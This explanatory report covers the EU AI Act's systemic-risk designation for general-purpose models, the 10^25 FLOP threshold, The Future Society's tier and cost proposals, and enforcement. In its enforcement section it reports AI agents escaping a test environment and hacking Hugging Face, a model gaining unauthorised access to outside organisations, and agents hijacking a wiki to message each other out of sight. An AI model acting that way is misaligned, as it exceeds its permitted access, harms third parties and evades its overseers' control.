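# Felicity Reddel on the AI Act's systemic-risk designation and compute threshold

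## Who is Felicity Reddel, and what is on record from her about the AI Act?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Most of it covers products and services that use AI, but one chapter covers the underlying models and puts extra duties on companies that make the most capable ones. The main test is how much computation was used to train the model. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

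Felicity Reddel is a foresight analyst in Brussels who worked on this part of the law before it was final. Her former employer, The Future Society, and her current one, the Centre for Future Generations, have both published on it at length. No known article, report or interview about the final Act carries her name. Her public comments on the Act amount to a few remarks on a conference panel in February 2024.

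### Career

According to *Felicity Reddel*, a profile published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, she has a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence and a master's in engineering and policy analysis. She specialises in computational modelling, using agent-based models, which simulate many individual actors to see their combined effect, and system dynamics, which follows quantities that feed back on one another. Analysts use these tools when they cannot assign reliable probabilities to outcomes, as is often the case in AI policy. She did deep learning research at Adobe, worked on technology policy projects at the Dutch interior ministry, and then led work on general-purpose AI at The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. At the Centre, she covers advanced AI and neurotechnology.

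A second biography, FOSDEM's *Felicity Reddel* (2024), gives more detail. The Adobe job was an internship. At The Future Society she led the Reflection Group on General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models and researched how authorities would enforce the Act. She also studied the AI Office, which was still being planned and is now the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By February 2024 she had moved to the Centre, then called the International Center for Future Generations, but neither biography dates the move. The organisers of CPDP, a conference series, published the same text about her with no panel listed.

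Readers can easily mistake anything Max Reddel has written or said about the Act for hers, because the two share a surname, an employer and one of their subjects. He leads the Centre's work on advanced AI and, according to the Centre's notice *Announcing – Max Reddel*, had been there since November 2022.

### Models without an intended use

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a guide for lawyers, stays close to the legal wording and gives OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama as examples. The legal definition also mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data, the usual way of making such a model. The model is trained to predict parts of the data from other parts, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

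The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 was "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI", according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024). It based a finished system's level of risk on its intended purpose, roughly the application its developer has in mind. Software for grading school exams counts as high-risk, so its maker has to show that it is safe and unbiased. Social scoring systems are banned outright. Considering a system's purpose also limits the law's reach. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act* points out that the Act defines an AI system so broadly that, on a strict reading, the definition might include an elevator.

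ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, has no single purpose. It drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions, and its users keep finding new things to do with it. If a regulator applied rules only once a company had turned the model into a product with a definite use, the rules would fall on a company that did not train the model and has limited control over how it behaves. One model can also end up inside hundreds of products, more than any authority could check one at a time. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives much the same reason for having separate rules for these models, which is that a range of other systems are built on them.

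Lawmakers changed the bill during negotiations. CMS's *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024) links the change to the worldwide success of generative AI tools after the proposal came out. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argues that the institutions adapted in time by creating a dedicated regime for general-purpose AI models. He rejects the view that ChatGPT showed the law to be obsolete. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, also see a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but they are less sure that the EU can enforce the new rules or keep them up to date.

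The AI Act's timeline helps place what Reddel and the two organisations have said. The first draft appeared in April 2021, political agreement came in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024). The provisions on general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so for a year providers, the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market, had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

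### What training compute measures

Once legislators had decided to regulate models directly, they needed a way to identify the riskier ones without asking what each was for. The Future Society favoured using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a measure of speed, the number of operations a chip performs in a second. The Act's threshold is a total, so it doesn't matter whether a company reaches it in a month on many chips or in a year on fewer.

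For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

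Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is 90 per cent of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. If the developer trained a model of the same size on about 16.7 trillion tokens, the presumption would apply. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, ten thousand chips would need about 26 days to train the first version.

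The formula also shows how little one can learn about a model from its compute total. Half the parameters and twice the text give 9 × 10^24 again, but the two models may not be equally capable, and the formula ignores the quality of the text. Compute is useful because it can be estimated before training, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of text in advance, and so knows the approximate total. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) similarly argues that because a model's impact and uses are hard to predict, training compute can serve as a practical indicator of risk ahead of time.

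### The panel of February 2024

Reddel's remarks on the Act come from *Reducing the risks of open source AI models and optimizing upsides*, a 45-minute session on 4 February 2024 at FOSDEM, a Brussels conference for open-source developers. Negotiators had agreed on the Act two months earlier, and the Council of the EU approved the final version in May. FOSDEM's programme listed Jonathan Claybrough of the European Network for AI Safety as the opening speaker, Reddel and Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute as the experts, and Stefania Delprete as moderator. The transcript is machine-made and has no speaker labels, so one can identify speakers only from the order of the turns and from later references to "Felicity". Attributing words to Reddel therefore requires some caution, though the attribution looks safe for the main points.

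The subject was whether developers should publish their models' weights, the trained parameters. Reddel began with the benefits, faster innovation and wider access, and then named two dangers that grow with a model's capability. One is misuse, because anybody who has the weights can modify the model and use it for scams, cyberattacks or sexual content made without consent. The other is that publication cannot be undone, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, withdraw it or shut it down.

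When Delprete asked what good governance would look like, Reddel doubted that open models need many special rules. She thought much the same requirements could apply to them, though a developer who keeps the weights private will find it easier to comply because outsiders cannot remove the safeguards. On the AI Act, she said it made sense to aim many of the requirements at "the models that are the most advanced". She compared this with the Act's risk-based approach, which focuses effort where most of the risk comes from. She called the tiered approach, which sorts models into classes and puts heavier duties on the more capable ones, the equivalent for general-purpose AI.

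Her comparison fairly clearly supports the principle on which the Act singles out some models, but it was brief and came in an answer about open-source software. She did not say where the line between the tiers should be or what providers above it should have to do.

Reddel suggested letting vetted researchers from universities and civil society, and perhaps qualified people from the open-source community, examine a model without making its weights public. Many people could then look for faults, which is the usual argument for open source, without bad actors getting a copy. When an audience member asked about powerful companies working behind closed doors, she agreed that such concentration is a risk, but she thought forcing the companies to publish everything was the wrong remedy and vetted access a safer one. She also said openness is a matter of degree, since a developer can release some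 parts of a model and hold back others.

Reddel does not mention the 10^25 threshold in any of the panel remarks that can be traced to her, though she may well have had a view on it, given her work at The Future Society. Two remarks about the figure are easy to mistake for hers. A panellist, apparently Tsalidis, called it "a relatively decent threshold" and later told an online questioner that it was the lowest figure that had been politically possible. Claybrough added that he saw the threshold as something of a stopgap.

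### Who wrote the three documents

Positions on the threshold and on providers' duties have to be taken from the two organisations' publications. Three documents matter most. The earliest is The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint for dividing general-purpose AI into tiers. The second is the same organisation's compliance analysis, which estimates what the strictest rules then under discussion would cost a provider. The third is the Centre's article assessing the finished Act. It is undated, but it refers to the Council's approval of 21 May 2024 and treats the end of that year as still to come.

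| Document | Date | Publisher | Named authors | Reddel's documented connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint on tiers | 27 September 2023 | The Future Society | Nick Moës and Frank Ryan, listed as team members | Led the organisation's group on the same subject; not named on the blueprint's web page |
| Cost memo | December 2023 | The Future Society | None; credited to the organisation | Worked there at some time before February 2024; not named |
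| Article on the final Act | 2024, after 21 May | Centre for Future Generations | None on the Centre's site; Tech Policy Press published it first | On the Centre's foresight team by February 2024; not named on the Centre's page |

Her link to the blueprint is the closest of the three. She led The Future Society's group on general-purpose AI, and the blueprint compiles two years of the organisation's research on that subject, so it probably includes some of her work. That is an inference from her job, though, and a list of team members on a web page may not name everyone who contributed. The inference is weak for the cost memo, because she may already have left the organisation when it appeared.

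No byline connects her to any of the three texts, so their arguments are treated here as the organisations' own. The Centre's article calls for a foresight unit inside the AI Office, and she is a foresight analyst, but that overlap doesn't show that she contributed to it, because the Centre has a whole foresight team and Max Reddel was also working there on advanced AI.

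## What did The Future Society propose before the threshold was set?

The Future Society published its blueprint in September 2023, during the AI Act's trilogues, the closed negotiations between the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission. Parliament wanted duties for every provider of a foundation model, which is what most documents that year called a general-purpose AI model. The Future Society argued for duties that rise with a model's capabilities.

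### Three tiers

The Future Society proposed three tiers of duties. The lowest was for generative AI systems, the finished products that write text or make images, and it counted more than 400 providers of them. The middle tier was for Type-I models, general-purpose models short of the cutting edge, with about 14 providers. The top tier was for Type-II models, the cutting-edge ones, with about ten. Six companies made both types of model, so the upper two tiers covered roughly 18 companies. Type-II providers would have to meet all the requirements, Type-I providers some of them, and providers of generative systems fewer still. Treating models and systems separately keeps the rules proportionate, because a small firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model does not take on that company's duties.

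The tiers depend on how general a model's capabilities are, which The Future Society thought predicts risk quite well. This is plausible because people can misuse a model in more ways if it can do more kinds of task. But there was no agreed measure of generality in 2023, so the blueprint uses training compute as an approximation. The organisation wanted regulators to update this measure over time and to rely on it only until better ones existed.

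This reasoning uses compute to infer generality and generality to infer risk, and either inference can be wrong. For example, a specialised model for designing proteins might be dangerous without being general or requiring much compute to train.

Others had already suggested regulating by compute. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis of the final deal, traces the suggestion to the Center for AI Governance and mentions a July 2023 paper that floated 10^26 FLOP as a simple cut-off. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, lists compute among several possible criteria. Part of its argument is that a company that can pay for a very large training run can probably also pay for compliance.

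### The dispute over compute

The Commission suggested a two-tier compromise in early autumn. Its officials had not yet chosen a dividing line, though one said that "size could be a criterion", according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models*. Spain, which held the Council presidency, then circulated a three-tier plan for the trilogue of 24 October. According to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would have transparency duties, "very capable" ones would have more, and a third set of rules would cover widely used systems. The plan would use compute to identify the very capable models and the number of users to identify the widely used systems.

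Google objected in a paper it sent to member states that month. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, obtained the companies' position papers through freedom of information requests. It reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. But in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked them to reject the tier for widely used systems. For the most advanced models, it proposed a code of practice written with industry and outside experts. If lawmakers insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted them to sort models by tested performance, much as regulators judge a car by crash tests and not by how it was made.

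Google's best reason was efficiency. More compute brings more capability only while the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and developers keep changing all of them. Google pointed to LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that performed surprisingly well, and to models that learn from the output of larger ones. A fixed threshold could miss such models. Google's LoRA example is poor, because LoRA is a method for adapting an existing model with little compute and has little bearing on what training one from scratch requires.

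Google also gave the example of two models trained with the same number of operations, where one developer checks the data for bias and tests the model continuously while the other does much less. Equal compute doesn't make the two models equally safe, but this is a weaker objection to the blueprint than it seems, because the blueprint uses compute only to determine which developers have to meet the requirements. Both developers would have to meet them, and the careful one would already have done much of the work.

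The Future Society's best reason was timing, since a performance test, unlike a compute estimate, needs a trained model and some agreement on what to test. Google conceded that benchmarks were "still very nascent" and that scale and capability were associated for the time being. Google also opposed compulsory outside testing before and after release, and wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to define the evaluations. Car makers must submit to safety tests, so the comparison with them supports a stricter regime than Google wanted.

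Neither The Future Society nor Google thought compute was a lasting measure, but they disagreed about what to do until better tests existed. The Future Society would have imposed binding duties based on an imperfect measure, while Google would have left the most advanced models to a voluntary code. Google had an obvious interest in the outcome, since Corporate Europe Observatory, using The Future Society's estimate, names it as one of the roughly ten companies in the top tier.

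The European AI Forum and the European developers Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic went further than Google and denied that a given number of operations correlates with anything except a model's size. They proposed sorting models by openness. A provider that published its model, the documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations, while closed models would need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

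Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) proposed another criterion for the heavier tier: a model's demonstrated impact on society, measured for example by paying customers, applications built on it or number of queries. The AI Office would choose the threshold and could change it quickly. Impact is arguably closer than compute to what a regulator cares about, but most of these figures are available only once people are using the model. Stanford allowed for other measures if nobody could find a workable measure of impact in time.

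### What strict rules would cost

Agreement on tiers had seemed close after the October meeting, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law itself, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. Five days later DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), from the digital industry's trade associations, warned that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market. That figure is for a company selling a product, but the dispute was about companies that train models. Small businesses did not all support the industry position, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* supported tiers.

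In its December memo, The Future Society estimated model developers' cost of complying with Article 28b of Parliament's draft, the strictest version under discussion. The article required providers to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, write extensive documentation and run a quality management system. The estimate includes only the work that the article would add to what companies already did. It draws on public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and testing organisations, and the cost of similar checks in other industries.

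For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the estimate has three parts:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five extra people work for three months. Three are operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are specialists on €424,906, the highest salary the organisation found in a job advertisement from Anthropic.
- **External evaluation, €101,162.** One round costs about €92,000, made up of ten expert days at $3,000 each, a flat fee of €30,000 and a month of support from the provider's staff. The memo allows for a 10 per cent chance that the model fails and needs a second round, which multiplies the cost by 1.1.
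- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** This comes from the Commission's own 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems.

The parts add up to €823,662. The Future Society put the investment needed to build such a model at €60,683,754, and divided the compliance cost by the two sums together:

823,662 / (60,683,754 + 823,662) = 1.34%

Larger models take longer to evaluate and, on the memo's assumptions, fail the first evaluation more often. Compliance costs still rise far more slowly than investment.

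| Training compute | Investment | Compliance cost | Compliance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | €456.5 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,992.5 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

### How far the estimate holds

The Future Society based all its investment figures on GPT-4. It assumed that OpenAI needed about 25,000 A100 chips at $12,500 each, then added other hardware, energy and half of what OpenAI reportedly spent on staff in 2022. For other model sizes, it scaled the hardware and energy costs in proportion to compute but kept salaries at €41.4 million.

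That choice matters most for the smallest model. At 10^24 FLOP, salaries make up 68 per cent of the investment, because the calculation uses the same payroll even though the developer has less than a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Excluding salaries raises the compliance share from 1.34 per cent to about 4 per cent. The higher figure is too high for a company that also buys its chips, since every developer has to pay staff, but 1.34 per cent is probably too low for a small company.

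The memo also counts the full purchase price of the chips, although a company can reuse them for other models or rent them instead. The Future Society argued that developers are limited by the capital they have to raise, which the accounting cost of a single training run understates. It said that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for cutting-edge training and that leading developers tended to buy their own chips. It also regarded compliance as an investment that improves a company's reputation and its access to business customers, so it compared one investment with another and ignored the resale value of both.

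These reasons are fair for a model like GPT-4 but weaker at 10^24, where the memo's chip budget of €13.5 million would buy only about 1,160 A100s, a much easier order for a cloud company to fill. A developer with 18 employees, the size Corporate Europe Observatory gave for the French start-up Mistral in November 2023, would invest about €7.5 million if it paid each of them €200,000 a year and rented hardware for, say, a fifth of the purchase price. Compliance would cost roughly 10 per cent of that. European salaries would reduce the compliance bill as well, but a cost of that order is no longer negligible.

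Other estimates of GPT-4's cost depend on the same choice. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, the source of the memo's hardware breakdown, puts the cost at half a billion dollars. Its agreement with the memo is only limited confirmation, because both estimates draw on OpenAI's reported spending of over $400 million in 2022. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) spread the price of hardware over its useful life and put chips and staff at tens of millions of dollars each for models such as GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, the research group that published the study, hardware makes up 47 to 67 per cent of development costs in their breakdown, compared with about 90 per cent in the memo's figures for GPT-4. If GPT-4 had cost €100 million on this basis, compliance would still have been only about 1 per cent of that.

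The compliance cost is just as uncertain. The Future Society called Article 28b an "upper bound", which is reasonable as a description of how strict the rules could become, but complying could cost more than the memo estimated. The memo has no separate line for governing training data or for fixing the problems evaluators find, and it assumes that every model passes on the second attempt. If compliance cost ten times the estimate, the share would be 2.2 per cent for GPT-4 and about 12 per cent at 10^24. Stanford CRFM would not estimate the cost of its own heavier tier with any confidence, though it too expected that cost to be marginal compared with the cost of building and running such models.

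The conclusion that developers could afford strict rules therefore looks sound for models of GPT-4's size but doubtful for small developers near 10^24 FLOP. Yet The Future Society recommended binding requirements at 10^24 FLOP that were stricter than those then under negotiation, "with great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. It described its figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations, made before any technical standards existed, and such figures hardly support that much confidence. A cost estimate also cannot show that models of this size are dangerous enough to need the duties, so that part of the case depends on the blueprint's link between compute, generality and risk.

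Negotiators had discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. On 8 December they agreed on 10^25, ten times the figure in the memo. By The Future Society's count, private companies had by then trained ten models above 10^24 FLOP, only two of which were above 10^25: GPT-4 and, subject to confirmation, one from the American start-up Inflection.

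## How does the final Act single out a model, and what must its provider then do?

The final Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread through products built on the model. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

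Only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather does not qualify, however much compute its training used. The Act's systemic-risk rules therefore probably do not cover a narrow protein-design model, even a dangerous one. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

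The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the legal text as of July 2026, sets out two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Until the Commission specifies tools and benchmarks for measuring such capabilities, a company can use little besides the compute figure to judge whether its model qualifies.

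### Notification and rebuttal

Take an invented Model A, with 250 billion parameters and a training text of 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. In practice, the provider learns this before the model crosses the threshold because, under the guidelines, companies should estimate total training compute before a large training run starts. In the notice, the company gives that total to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the figure. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, because later training of the same model adds to the total.

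The provider of Model A can send arguments against classification with its notice. The obvious argument is that the model, despite its size, is not among the most advanced. The provider would support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training has not finished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will look for arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason against classification. If a model could help someone build a weapon but refuses such requests, the Commission still considers the risk present and treats the refusals as part of how the provider must address it.

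Sending arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. In 2023, Model A would have used more compute than GPT-4. A few years later, the same model could be well behind the most advanced ones, and its provider would have a stronger case against designation, although the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

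### What counts towards the total

The six-times formula covers only the training passes themselves. The guidelines ask providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which can make a difference near the threshold. Model B, also invented, has 100 billion parameters and trained on 13.3 trillion tokens, for a total of about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose, though, that some of the training text was synthetic. The provider had a model of the same size write 12 trillion tokens, kept the best tenth and did not publish the data. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

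2 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The discarded text also counts, because the provider needed it to select the best tenth. Model B's total would then be 1.04 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

Providers need not count compute used for evaluations, for failed experiments whose results they discard, or for generating synthetic data that anyone can access. When a smaller model learns from a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, they also need not count the compute used to train the parent. This last exclusion leaves open the gap Google warned of in 2023.

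A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Model A, a third is 10^25 FLOP. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the test for a model in the systemic-risk class becomes a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For Model A, this is a stricter test. A company whose modification meets the test has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might be that large, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

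### Designation below the threshold

If Model B used no synthetic data and stays at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its provider does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission can still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria the Commission must consider. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* gives the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and training compute. The other four, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and evaluations, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. Evaluations can cover how autonomously the model works and which tools it can access.

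Model B might qualify through its reach or its capabilities. If 12,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it, the Annex presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market, because the threshold is 10,000. This settles only one criterion, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so a popular but weak model need not end up in the class. Model B might instead have few customers but be unusually capable, for example because it learned from a much larger model and can carry out long tasks on its own. An FAQ by the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

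The Act addresses Google's objection through designation, but this depends on the Commission finding out about the model. Model A's provider must notify the Commission, but nobody has to report Model B. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold if its provider didn't notify it. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and the provider risks a fine.

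Model B's duties begin when the Commission informs its provider of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision, and must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Neither the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) nor its overview page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, names a model that the Commission has listed or designated.

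### The four duties and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two requirements unless their model is in the systemic-risk class. For open-source models in that class, the Act comes close to Reddel's view at FOSDEM that open models need few special rules.

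Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises them. The Act describes each duty in about a sentence. The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns them into procedures in its Safety and Security chapter, the part written for these models.

A provider must first evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. Under the Code, companies also agree to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

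The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that arise from the model's development, release or use. The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control over the model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories decide in advance what level of each risk they will accept. When they release a model, they report their findings on it to the AI Office.

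The third duty is to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission takes "serious incident" to include major cybersecurity breaches, among them cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. The Code replaces the vague wording of the Act with deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

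| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Finally, the Act requires the provider to protect the model and the hardware it runs on with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Under the Code, this protection must stop at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The minimum does not cover outside attackers who work for a state, although they are the hardest to keep out.

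Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow it and may count that in their favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions.

### Who checks the companies?

The Centre for Future Generations thought in 2024 that this regime had a loophole. Companies test their own models, check their own security and report the results, and the AI Office steps in if they do it badly. The Centre expected this to be enough for models like GPT-4, whose potential for harm was still fairly familiar. It wanted compulsory outside evaluation for the next generation. Before development, evaluators would check whether the company's security and its plans for keeping the model under control matched the capabilities it expected. Before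 deployment, they would look for dangerous capabilities that had emerged in training.

Its main argument was that the AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, but this cannot undo the damage once someone has stolen the weights and removed the safeguards. A second argument was that companies cannot assess these risks alone, because there is no established science of safe AI. That is less persuasive, since outside evaluators would lack the same science, though they would be independent of the company's commercial interest in a release.

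The Code has met part of the demand. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. Signatories could use the second exception often in the first years. According to the guidelines, the field of outside evaluators is still developing and its methods may be inconsistent, and enforcement will take this into account. The Code also has no equivalent of the Centre's check before development. A company has to tell the Commission that it plans a large training run, but it does not need approval to begin.

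The criticism therefore still applies to the law, which does not require outside evaluation, but it applies less to companies that have signed the Code.

The AI Office's own powers are the other part of the answer, as the Centre conceded. The Office can request information, evaluate a model itself and demand measures up to a recall. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026), an implementing regulation of 20 July 2026 sets out how the Commission evaluates models, including through APIs (the interfaces that let other software use a model).

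Using these powers requires qualified staff. In 2024 the Centre warned that private companies paid up to ten times as much as the AI Office for technical roles. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies as enforcement began. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In October, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that some within the EU had criticized the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

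### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients. A provider that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it ignores that too.

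These questions had become pressing over the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission is investigating both companies, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, also reports that the Commission demanded information from the two companies.

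The incidents also tested the duty to report. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post was published.

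In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI has filed an incident report, but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether it reported in time.

Regnier had warned on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The steps Virkkunen has described are much milder, since a request for information is the least intrusive of the Commission's powers.

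A stronger measure could run into a legal problem, because the hacks happened during testing and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and providers must assess risks throughout it. The two could be reconciled if the duties cover a model's development only when the company eventually releases it, but the Commission would then have little to enforce while a model is still in the lab. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest before deployment, which is when the Centre wanted compulsory outside checks.

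## Is 10^25 FLOP the right threshold, and how can it be changed?

In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations called sorting models by compute pragmatic and, though imperfect, the best method available. It also praised the 10^25 FLOP threshold as the most ambitious so far. The US executive order then in force used 10^26 FLOP, and a lower threshold covers more models. As far as is known, Reddel has not published her own view of the number.

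The Centre was more worried that the requirements for the largest models could be out of date before they took effect, because the next generation might arrive as early as December 2024. It was roughly right about compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, about 22 times as much as was used for GPT-4. Grok-3 was released before the rules began to apply in August 2025.

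The Centre's remedy was a foresight unit inside the AI Office. The unit would study trends in compute and build scenarios of how large training runs might become and what the resulting models could do. The Office would use these scenarios to decide whom to hire and which new risks to prepare for. The Centre was disappointed that the Commission had set up the Office without such a unit, but thought there was still time to add one.

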